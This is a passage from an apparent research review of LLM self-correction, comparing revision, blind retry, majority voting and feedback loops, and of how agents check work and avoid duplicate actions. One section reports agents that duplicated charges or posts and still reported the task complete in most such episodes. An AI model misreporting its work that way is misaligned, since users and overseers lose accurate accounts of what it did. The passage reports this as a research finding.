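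The gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 BoolQ runs, but in only 5 of 28 GSM8K runs and 5 of 25 Corr2Cause runs. Gating is difficult partly because a gate needs to predict whether revision will help, which is different from predicting whether the answer is wrong. An uncertain answer may still be wrong after another pass, in which case the extra pass costs money without improving the answer.

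Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't show that every gate was tested only on questions it had not been trained on, and Zhang could check complete before-and-after records for only two GSM8K settings. The counts of repaired and spoiled answers also come from different summaries than the gate accuracies, so the counts and accuracies may not cover the same questions.

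Chen, Qu and Wang found that gates could help even less once they removed the formatting effects. Their smallest models changed many answers, but the models' confidence was too unreliable for deciding which changes to accept. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed so few answers that even perfect selection would have added at most about 3.6 points.

### Is it harder to find errors or to fix them?

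If models could fix their errors but not find them, telling them which answers were wrong would solve most of the problem. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* with 709 multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a mathematics problem and a chosen answer, which might be wrong, and the model had to pick which of four lines of reasoning led to that answer.

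When the models revised without help, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. Their accuracy still barely moved. Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option:

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Gain over unaided revision, in points | Repair rate when told it was wrong |
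|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 1.1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 6.5 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 7.4 | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 3.5 | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 5.9 | 16.8% |

A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude did better than that, and Mistral and Llama did much worse. Even when told which answers were wrong, Mistral and Llama were seriously limited by their ability to fix them. Much of the benefit of telling models whether their answers were right came from protecting the right ones, since the models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right.

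Detection was the weaker step on another task, guessing the score from 1 to 10 that a reviewer had given a film. The models revised wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones, and revision made all five models less accurate. These are older models, but the newer GPT-5.2 also lost about 1 point when it revised its answers to the mathematics questions.

Tao and colleagues gave the models only a verdict. A model may do better if it knows where the error is, as Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 for mistakes in written reasoning. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats locating an error as a separate step between detecting and correcting it. It also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair. If so, revision would become less useful as initial accuracy rises, because there would be fewer errors to fix and the share that gets fixed would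 tend to fall.

### When the question contains its own check

When a question is easy to check but hard to solve, revision can help even without outside information, because the model may not have worked out everything that follows from the question on its first attempt. Tao and colleagues argue that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer unless it brings in outside information, which is too strong for questions of this kind.

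*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case, Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Revision without feedback improved all five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 97% to 100%.

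Claude Haiku 4.5's rates depend a lot on the task. Besides SAT, the table includes BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The rates are calculated from Stav and colleagues' counts.

| Benchmark | Initial accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
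| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | +3.2 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

On HLE, Haiku lost more than three quarters of its right answers when it revised, but it had so few to lose that its score still rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. This looks more like switching between guesses than correcting errors. On SAT, the model repaired most of its errors and lost no right answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with fresh attempts, so some of the SAT gain may come from extra computation alone.

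### How the wording changes both rates

An instruction to look for mistakes can make a model more willing to change its answer, whether or not the answer is wrong. Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models, using the same first answers to BoolQ's yes/no questions about short passages. Two prompts encouraged the models to keep their answers, two encouraged them to switch, and a neutral one told them to double-check but not to change an answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch produced more useful changes, but harmful changes increased faster.

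Tao and colleagues told models that the earlier answer was another annotator's and that they didn't have to agree with it. When the researchers instead told models to revise film ratings only if they could identify a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, wrote a prompt that makes the model justify any change. It first has the model judge whether its previous answer is likely to be correct, and to continue "only if there is a clear reason to doubt it". At the end, the model should keep the old answer unless another option is clearly better. They compared this prompt with two simpler ones on a set of common-sense questions:

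| Revision prompt | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Review the answer and correct it if necessary | 52.9% | 79.0% |
| Review each option step by step | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Change the answer only for a clear reason | 68.1% | 82.6% |

Llama did much better when the prompt demanded a clear reason than when it only asked for a review, and better still with a step-by-step review. Demanding a reason may have protected right answers but also prevented some corrections. We can't confirm this from the scores, because Elenjical and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the first answers or how many changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

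One study reports a threefold improvement in recovery from errors across two benchmarks. Human judges found that Qwen recovered from 12 of 24 errors with prompts for planning, monitoring and evaluation, compared with 7 of 43 with simpler prompts. The samples are small, and the model made different errors under each set of prompts. The recovery rate also doesn't count correct answers that a prompt may lead the model to change to wrong ones.

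The order in which a model sees candidate answers can affect both how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich had a model choose among four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the list raised the share of wrong answers corrected from about 26% to 35%, but also raised the share of right answers spoiled from about 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems.

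### What new evidence changes

An agent that can fetch data may be able to improve all four factors. It can detect a gap by comparing the files it has opened with the files the question requires. Once it has the missing file, it can often repair the answer by repeating a simple calculation. A false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary search, as long as the agent keeps its original answer when the search finds nothing to contradict it.

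Suppose an agent answers 100 questions like the one about return rates. It gets 95 right, and the other five are wrong because it failed to open a file. A completeness check catches four of these, and the agent finds the missing file and corrects all four answers. The check also sends back ten right answers, and the agent spoils one of them. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. With the rates in the first example, revision lowered accuracy by 3 points from the same starting point.

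These numbers are invented, but they differ for a real reason: the agent can't learn June's return rate by rereading the April and May files.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and likewise concluded that self-correction works on tasks that can use reliable external feedback. Reliability matters because extra material can mislead. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by another model, Mistral. Because all the programs worked at the start, the experiment could not show whether that material would have helped repair broken ones.

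Most studies of revision without feedback have little bearing on an agent whose main problem is missing data. BoolQ and GSM8K questions include all the information needed to answer them, so a model that fails has usually misread or misused it. The negative results are a good reason not to have an agent reread every answer and rewrite it freely, but they don't show whether returning to the search step works. To find out, researchers have to measure how often tool-using agents, such as those working at a command line, notice a gap, find the right document and leave sound answers alone.

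## Does checking and going back beat simply trying again?

Even when a second pass repairs more answers than it spoils, spending the same tokens on a fresh attempt can work better. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small coding model solved 56.6% of a set of programming tasks at the first attempt. It solved 68.8% when it had up to eight more tries and could see its failed program and the test output, but 74.9% with eight more tries and no feedback.

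A fair comparison gives each method the same budget of attempts, tokens or dollars. Many comparisons don't. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of office software skills, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 scored 32.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 in a single turn. The agent also had feedback from running its code, up to an hour per task and a free choice of tools, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking and repairing.

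### What blind retry achieves

Suppose an agent makes a fresh attempt, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the harness repeats this until the checker accepts one. Each attempt is right with probability $p$. The checker has a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The answer is right and the checker accepts it, with probability $p(1-f)$.
- The answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$.
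- The checker rejects the answer, with probability $r = pf + (1-p)d$, and the agent starts again.

The harness delivers a right answer on attempt $k$ if the checker rejects the first $k-1$ attempts and then accepts a right one. Adding up over all $k$ gives the final accuracy:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r^{k-1}\,p(1-f) = \frac{p(1-f)}{1-r} = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

With $p = 0.5$, $f = 0.1$ and $d = 0.6$, this is $0.45/0.65$, or 69%. The agent needs an average of $1/0.65 \approx 1.5$ attempts per question. So a checker that misses four in ten errors still raises accuracy by 19 points, even though the process never identifies what went wrong. A loop that goes back to an earlier step has to beat 69%, not the original 50%.

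The same result is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-f}{1-d}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of retries. Once the harness allows enough retries for the checker to accept an answer, only a better checker or better attempts will improve accuracy. To reach 90% in this example, the checker would have to catch 90% of the errors. Stroebl and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that resampling keeps improving accuracy only with a perfect checker, because an imperfect one accepts some wrong answers.

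The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that $p$ is the same for every question, and that the checker's mistakes are independent across attempts. Real questions differ in difficulty. If half of them have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.1$, the average is still 0.5, but blind retry gets 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, or 58% overall instead of 69%.

A simulation in *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with real answers. It applied an artificial checker to answers from Llama 3.1 8B, rejecting 5% of the right ones and accepting 25% of the wrong ones. On GSM8K, where single attempts were right 81.3% of the time, the formula predicts a final accuracy of 94%, but the simulation gave 90.3%. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark where single attempts were right 46.5% of the time, the formula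 predicts 77%, but the simulation gave 63.1%.

A loop's repair rate needs a similar baseline. If an agent fixes 35% of the errors it detects, it beats blind retry only if fresh attempts at the same questions would succeed less than 35% of the time.

### Repair against blind retry in code

Verma's main experiment used 378 short programming tasks from the benchmark MBPP+ and three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model made one attempt at every task and then had up to eight retries at those it had failed. Only the text that Verma added to the original instructions differed:

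| Model | First attempt | Nothing added (blind retry) | Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Failed program and test output | Failed program, test output and a request to diagnose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The bare notice serves as a placebo because it shows the old program without giving any information about the fault. Compared with blind retry, it lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 points at 3B, so seeing the failed program hurt performance. Replacing the notice with real test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, but none of these differences was statistically significant. At 7B, the methods scored too closely to tell which was better.

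The larger model had fewer failures left to fix, but that doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because the gap also shrank as a share of failed tasks. At 1.5B, blind retry fixed 42% of the failed tasks and test output fixed 28%. At 7B, the shares were 38% and 35%.

Verma gave each method the same number of retries but did not match the number of tokens. Blind retry generated the fewest tokens at every model size, so matching on tokens would have given it a few more attempts. For the two larger models, however, it generated only slightly fewer tokens than retrying with plain test output. Only the version that asked for a diagnosis generated far more, between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many. About half of the possible gain came within the first two retries.

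According to Verma, Olausson and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that self-repair is often no better than drawing more independent samples. Verma added a placebo to separate the effect of seeing the old program from the effect of the diagnosis.

The scores are higher than a working agent could expect, because retries stopped when a program passed the same tests that decided the final score. The checker therefore had a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that a retry baseline may use only the failure signals that the finished product will have. All of Verma's versions had the same advantage, so their ranking may well hold with weaker tests. But blind retry produces a greater variety of wrong programs, so there are more chances that weaker tests will pass one by mistake.

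### Anchoring

Verma suspected that seeing the old program was holding the models back, and measured how similar each new program was to the one before it. Under blind retry, 2–14% of the new programs were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 33–68% when the model could see the old program. This is the anchoring that Cao and colleagues tried to avoid in their harness.

The harm seems to come from the model's own failed attempt rather than from a longer prompt distracting a small model, because accuracy did not measurably change when Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced the number of near-identical programs by about a third. This may be why, at 3B and 7B, that version did best of the three versions that showed the model its old program.

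Anchoring hurt the weakest model most. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved only 20.1% of the tasks on its first attempt, the placebo did 13.8 points worse than blind retry, compared with 4.5 points for the 6.7B version. Across six configurations, the penalty shrank almost steadily as first-attempt accuracy rose. That makes sense, since a nearly correct program is more useful to copy than a hopeless one. But six configurations are few, and two of them are the same model stored at different precision.

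If the trend continued, anchoring would hardly matter for the strongest models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on problems with an incorrect draft in view. The prompt told each model to verify the draft before writing its own solution. These are some of the results on two mathematics competitions, with 13 and 21 problems and 16 answers to each:

| Model | AIME 2025, fresh | AIME 2025, wrong draft in view | HMMT 2025, fresh | HMMT 2025, wrong draft in view |
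|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The two proprietary models lost far less accuracy than the open ones, and GPT-5 barely changed on the 2024 papers. The drafts came from three strong open models, so the table measures the effect of seeing a wrong solution in general, rather than the effect of a model seeing its own. Models still lost accuracy when told outright that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop, with each answer serving as the draft for the next. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent answers kept improving.

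Small models are also poor at working out what went wrong, which may explain why Verma's test output added so little. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then used it to try the question again. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points. The study did not include a blind retry for comparison, so even that gain may have come from the extra attempt.

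### Seven methods against a majority vote

On mathematics problems, an agent can improve its accuracy without a checker by answering several times and taking a majority vote. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods against majority voting, using the same number of tokens. Mirzaei tested all seven on the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models and four on the 7B model. Each setting used 150 questions from either GSM8K or MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

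Mirzaei counted every token that each method generated, including critiques and reflections. For the baseline, each model answered every question 16 times. Mirzaei took votes among random subsets of those answers to plot accuracy against tokens used, then read off the accuracy at each method's token count. On GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine on the smallest model used 1,784 tokens per question and scored 72.0%, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 78.3%.

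In 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than voting. Ten were significantly worse, and the other 26 were too close to call. Under a stricter correction for making so many comparisons at once, two of the ten losses remained significant. (Parts of the paper still give totals of 28 comparisons and six losses, which leave out the 7B results.)

The losses all came from methods in which the model inspects its own work. There were three of these: Self-Refine, a version of Reflexion that always reflects and retries, and a method that generates eight answers and has the model pick the best. All 18 of their results were below the vote, by this many points:

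| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Reflexion, forced to retry | Model picks from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 |

Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single step-by-step answer in five of the six settings. Revision did no net harm, but it generated about five or six times as many tokens for the same score. With that many tokens, voting got more answers right.

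Picking from eight answers allows a cleaner test, because Mirzaei could compare the model's choice with a majority vote over the same eight. The majority vote beat the model's choice by 5.3 to 17.3 points at 1.5B and 3B. At 7B, the difference was 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, neither statistically significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When the two disagreed and one was right, it was still usually the majority.

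Reflexion in its published form prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and retries only if the check fails. With the 1.5B model, all 300 answers passed the check, including the 120 that were wrong. The method therefore never retried, and amounted to a single answer plus a short, useless check. It still came out slightly ahead of the vote at equal compute, because it used so little. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of those from MATH-500. Mirzaei sensibly recommends that anyone who reports results for such a loop also report how often it triggers.

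Mirzaei limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. This hurts a method with one final answer more than a vote over many. Mirzaei also compared the methods on only the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every 7B output contained a readable answer. On these, letting the model pick from eight candidates did 2.7 points better than voting with the same compute, a statistically significant difference. But these questions are easier than average, so neither this comparison nor the original is clearly the right one.

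The choice of how compute is measured tends to favour self-inspection. Mirzaei did not count the tokens a model reads, and a model that picks from eight answers has to read all of them. Independent attempts can also run at the same time, while each round of criticism has to wait for the previous one. However, voting needs answers that match exactly, so it cannot find a majority among eight draft reports. Self-criticism might do better than voting for such work.

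### Where feedback does help

Meir and colleagues found that the value of feedback depended on the model. They counted how many of GSM8K's 1,319 problems a model solved within a fixed number of attempts, using the known answers as the checker. Blind retry stayed on each problem until the model solved it. In the reflection version, the prompt for the next attempt said that the previous answer was wrong and included it. The table gives the share of problems solved after 1,319 attempts, or one per problem on average:

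| Model | Blind retry | Reflection | Reset-and-Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 32.1% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 39.9% | 93.2% |

Reflection improved the 70B model's result by nearly 15 points but had no effect on the 8B model's. Meir and colleagues limited reflection to five rounds per problem but let blind retry continue, so some of that gain may come from a difference in how long each method spent on hopeless problems.

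Reset-and-Discard, the paper's proposed method, changes only the order of the attempts. The model tries every problem once, drops those it has solved and then tries the rest again. Blind retry does so badly here because a few problems use up most of the budget. The 70B model never solved about 2.5% of the problems.

A fairer test of feedback is to add it to Reset-and-Discard, since both versions then work through the problems in the same way. After twice as many attempts, the 70B model had solved 97.5% of the problems with feedback and 97.0% without. The 8B model had solved 94.2% with feedback and 98.2% without. This fits the findings on anchoring, in which seeing its old answer hurts the weaker model more, but feedback helped the stronger model only slightly.

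*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that feedback clearly beat blind retry even with small models. Two coding models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote programs to control a robot, which restarted from the original scene after each failure. Within five retries, template-based feedback recovered 85.3% of 252 initial failures, compared with 68.3% for blind retry. But feedback from a different episode worked about as well, as did one fixed piece of advice per task. The models apparently benefited from general guidance about the task, which a designer could have put in the first prompt.

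Seeing a failed attempt may help a model avoid the same failure when it can make a very large number of attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) reports a test of a 1.7B model on AIME 2025 that compared independent attempts with pairs in which the second attempt was conditioned on the failure of the first. Independent attempts did slightly better when there were only a few, but the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer attempts. Success here means that at least one attempt was right, so an agent would need a perfect checker to benefit fully.

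Confidence can also reduce the number of tokens refinement uses. *CoRefine* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On four mathematics competitions, an 8B model used 58–80% fewer tokens with this method than with a 20-answer majority vote, and its accuracy ranged from 4.6 points lower to 8.7 points higher. But a vote may not need 20 answers. Mirzaei's curves flatten well before that, so a vote using as few tokens as CoRefine might have scored nearly as well as the 20-answer vote.

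The gap in computation was much larger in *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). Their method takes eight solutions through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction before voting, which requires 104 model calls. The ordinary vote in their main comparison used eight calls. Refinement usually won, but Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same amount of computation.

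Few matched-budget tests cover the leading models of 2026. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that majority voting beat repeated revision on AIME 2025 for three models, but the strongest was Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Cao and colleagues' metacognitive harness beat random retries by about one question in 100. Verma's and Mirzaei's experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and in both, part of the penalty for looking back had almost disappeared at that size. Their results are a reason to include blind retry in every comparison, but they don't predict how a much stronger model would do.

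### Errors that repeat

Most of these experiments favour retrying because a small model makes many random slips, such as a wrong multiplication or a forgotten edge case, and the next attempt may well avoid them. That reason may not apply to an agent that gathers its own data, because some errors are systematic. If the agent's usual search misses a file, or if it misreads an ambiguous question, fresh attempts will tend to go wrong in the same way, as in the return-rate example, where every run would leave out June.

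Sampling alone produces less variety than the number of samples suggests. Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by the similarity of their reasoning. On average, two samples fell into about 1.2 groups, and 32 samples into only about 2.5. Some groups may contain correct solutions, so the number of groups doesn't directly measure error, but it does show how often a model repeats itself.

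For a purely systematic error, $p$ is 0. The formula then gives a final accuracy of 0 for any checker that sometimes misses errors. With a perfect checker, the agent keeps retrying until its budget runs out. Going back to the search can raise $p$ by giving the next attempt a document that the earlier ones lacked.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions from company files. For 80 of them, its usual search finds everything it needs, and each attempt is right 90% of the time. For the other 20, the search always misses a file it needs, so the answer is always wrong. With one attempt per question, the agent therefore gets 72 right on average.

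The harness can run more attempts and take a vote, or it can run a completeness check. The check takes a fifth as much work as an attempt. It flags 16 of the 20 questions with a missing file and eight of the other 80. For each flagged question, the agent returns to the search step, which takes another four fifths of the work of an attempt. The agent finds the file and corrects the answer for 12 of the 16, and leaves its answers to the eight wrongly flagged questions unchanged.

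Suppose instead that no files are missing and the agent has a 72% chance of answering each question correctly, with random slips causing its errors. The completeness check still raises some false alarms but has nothing to repair.

| Method | Cost in attempts per question | Right answers, 20 files missing | Right answers, random slips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| Vote of three | 3 | 78 | 81 |
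| Vote of five | 5 | 79 | 86 |
| Completeness check and return to search | 1.3–1.4 | 84 | 72 |

These numbers are invented, and a vote counts as right whenever most of its attempts are right. When files are missing, voting can't get past 80 however many attempts it uses, while the loop reaches 84 for less than half the cost of the smallest vote. When the errors are random slips, the loop wastes money. An agent will usually face some of each, so it could sensibly vote on calculations and check the evidence for gaps.

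The advantage of checking and going back depends on how good the diagnosis is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that resampling doesn't direct a model to its error, but that faulty feedback can direct it to the wrong place. If a test runs against an old version of a program, for example, the agent may start repairing code that the test never touched. The book also warns that a critique from another model call isn't new evidence if that model has seen only the same record. The feedback "June is missing" is useful because the agent can confirm it by listing the files.

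To avoid anchoring, the harness can pass on a note that names the missing file and leave out the old draft.

### When a retry sends the message twice

In the cases so far, a failed attempt has only used up tokens. An agent that sends emails or charges cards also has effects that clearing its context doesn't undo. If a harness takes a majority vote over five complete runs and each run emails the customer, the customer gets five emails. Retries and votes are safe for reading and calculating, but the harness has to keep the final action outside them.

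Even a single action can create this problem. Suppose the agent tells a payment service to charge a customer, and the call times out. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that the service may never have carried out the request, may still be working on it, or may have finished without the result showing up yet. A retry completes the task in the first case and charges the customer twice in the other two. RetryBench therefore replays each decision against several hidden states that fit what the agent could see. This helps distinguish a justified retry from one that happened to work, much as a support check helps distinguish an answer backed by evidence from a correct guess.

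Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services for payments, email, social posts and similar tasks. Most episodes included a fault. The prompts told the agents to perform every action exactly once. When a request succeeded but its confirmation was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. They usually looked for the charge or post before trying again, and found it.

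Checking before retrying failed when the original request was still on its way. The agent looked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. This happened in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%. Waiting rarely helped. In all 123 episodes in which an agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request, it still produced a duplicate, because the original took 90 seconds to arrive.

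A better model can't fully solve this, because the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet. Li proves this by comparing a case where the request was lost with one where it is only late. Until the late request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. Any agent that eventually retries in the first case will also retry in the second if the delay is long enough. It can be sure of avoiding a duplicate only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long, or if it hands the decision to someone who can find out which case it is.

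In Li's experiment, agents handed over the decision when they had no way to check. When a service didn't list past posts, the leading models asked a human operator in 87% of the episodes in which a faulty request had gone through, and duplicated only 13% of the posts. When the service had a list that didn't show recent posts, they trusted it and duplicated about 30%.

The reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key twice, it performs the action only once. When Li made keys available for every action, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the end. A harness could prevent both errors by assigning the keys itself.

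Harnesses can also make things worse. When Li added an ordinary automatic retry, which repeats a failed call without telling the model, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Users got little warning from the agents' final reports, because in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

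## How well do current agents check finished work on long tasks?

A benchmark score covers only the work an agent hands in, so it doesn't show whether the agent wrote a working program the first time or caught mistakes along the way. To measure how well agents check their work, researchers need to know whether the work was correct at the time of each check. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) determined this by replaying recorded runs.

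### Replaying a run to its first complete solution

Luo and colleagues tested ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model tried every task three times in the same simple harness, Terminus-2. Three language models then read the recording of each attempt and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution that it could have submitted. The researchers set up a fresh copy of the task, repeated the agent's commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official tests. The results, which the agent had no way to look up, showed whether its first complete solution was correct.

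In one task, the agent had to fill two gaps in a computer-checked proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. GLM-5.2 filled both gaps and then ran the proof checker, which rejected line 13. The model traced the error to an assumption it had applied in the wrong direction. It rewrote that step, ran the checker again and got no errors.

Most runs did not go so smoothly:

| Measure | Average of ten models | Range |
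|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| First complete solution was right | 31.9% | 12.0–49.2% |
| Checks exposed an error when the solution was wrong | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Checks exposed no error when the solution was right | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Solution was wrong when checks exposed an error | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Solution was right when checks exposed no error | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
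| Agent repaired a real error that its checks exposed | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |
| Final solution was right | 57.3% | 26.6–78.7% |

Terminus-2 doesn't tell models to test their work, so they checked it without prompting. Their work between the first complete solution and the final one raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 points. The failures came from errors that the checks missed or that the agents couldn't fix.

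The judges counted an error as exposed if a check's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked it, so some of the failed repairs may be failures to read the output. The judges also looked only at the first round of checks, before the agent changed anything in response. Multiplying each model's rates shows that repairs of errors exposed in that round account for about 19 of the 25.4 points. Most of the rest must come from wrong solutions that passed the first round but that the agent later improved. These later improvements made up nearly half of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 37-point rise. The 51.5% therefore describes solutions at an early stage, some of them drafts that the agent still meant to work on, and it isn't the share of final answers that were right.

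The judges are another source of error. On 20 hand-labelled runs, each of the three judges got between 77% and 87% of the labels right. Luo and colleagues used the judges' majority vote.

The strongest models had lower detection rates than the weak ones but were far better at repairs:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
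| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

Strong models have lower detection rates, probably because they write fewer programs that simply crash, which leaves errors that are harder to see. If so, the lower rates don't mean that these models are worse at checking. A fair comparison would give every model the same faulty solutions to check.

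Across the ten models in Luo and colleagues' data, repair rate and first-solution accuracy each have a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. Luo and colleagues emphasise the repair rate, but the better models may just be better at every stage. Six of the ten models come from one family, Qwen.

### Why a failed check is strong evidence and a passed one is weak

At the average rates, 1,000 first solutions would divide up like this, leaving aside the few checks that gave no result:

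| | Checks expose an error | Checks expose nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 418 | 263 | 681 |
| Right solution | 31 | 288 | 319 |

Of the 449 solutions that fail a check, 418 are wrong, or 93%. Of the 551 that pass, 288 are right, or 52%.

A retry loop delivers exactly the answers that pass its check, so the odds formula for blind retry also gives the odds that a passed solution is right. Here they are $0.47 \times 2.3 \approx 1.1$. With the same symbols, the odds that a failed solution is wrong are

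$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{d}{f} = 2.1 \times 6.3 \approx 13$$

A pass multiplies the odds of being right by only 2.3, while a failure multiplies the odds of being wrong by 6.3.

The difference arises because a single failed test, such as one that finds a required file missing or makes the program crash, is enough to show that a solution is wrong, while a passed test covers only the requirement it checks. If a task has ten requirements, the other nine may still be broken. The judges in this study counted even a narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, as a pass. In the return-rate example, an agent could confirm that its program runs and prints the name of a region, and West would pass.

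The rest of the difference comes from how hard the tasks were. If agents with the same checks got 90% of their first solutions right, about 95% of the solutions that passed the checks would be right, but only about 41% of those that failed would actually be wrong. On tasks as hard as these, the checks would have to detect about 95% of wrong solutions before 90% of the solutions that passed were right.

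### Testing the wrong target

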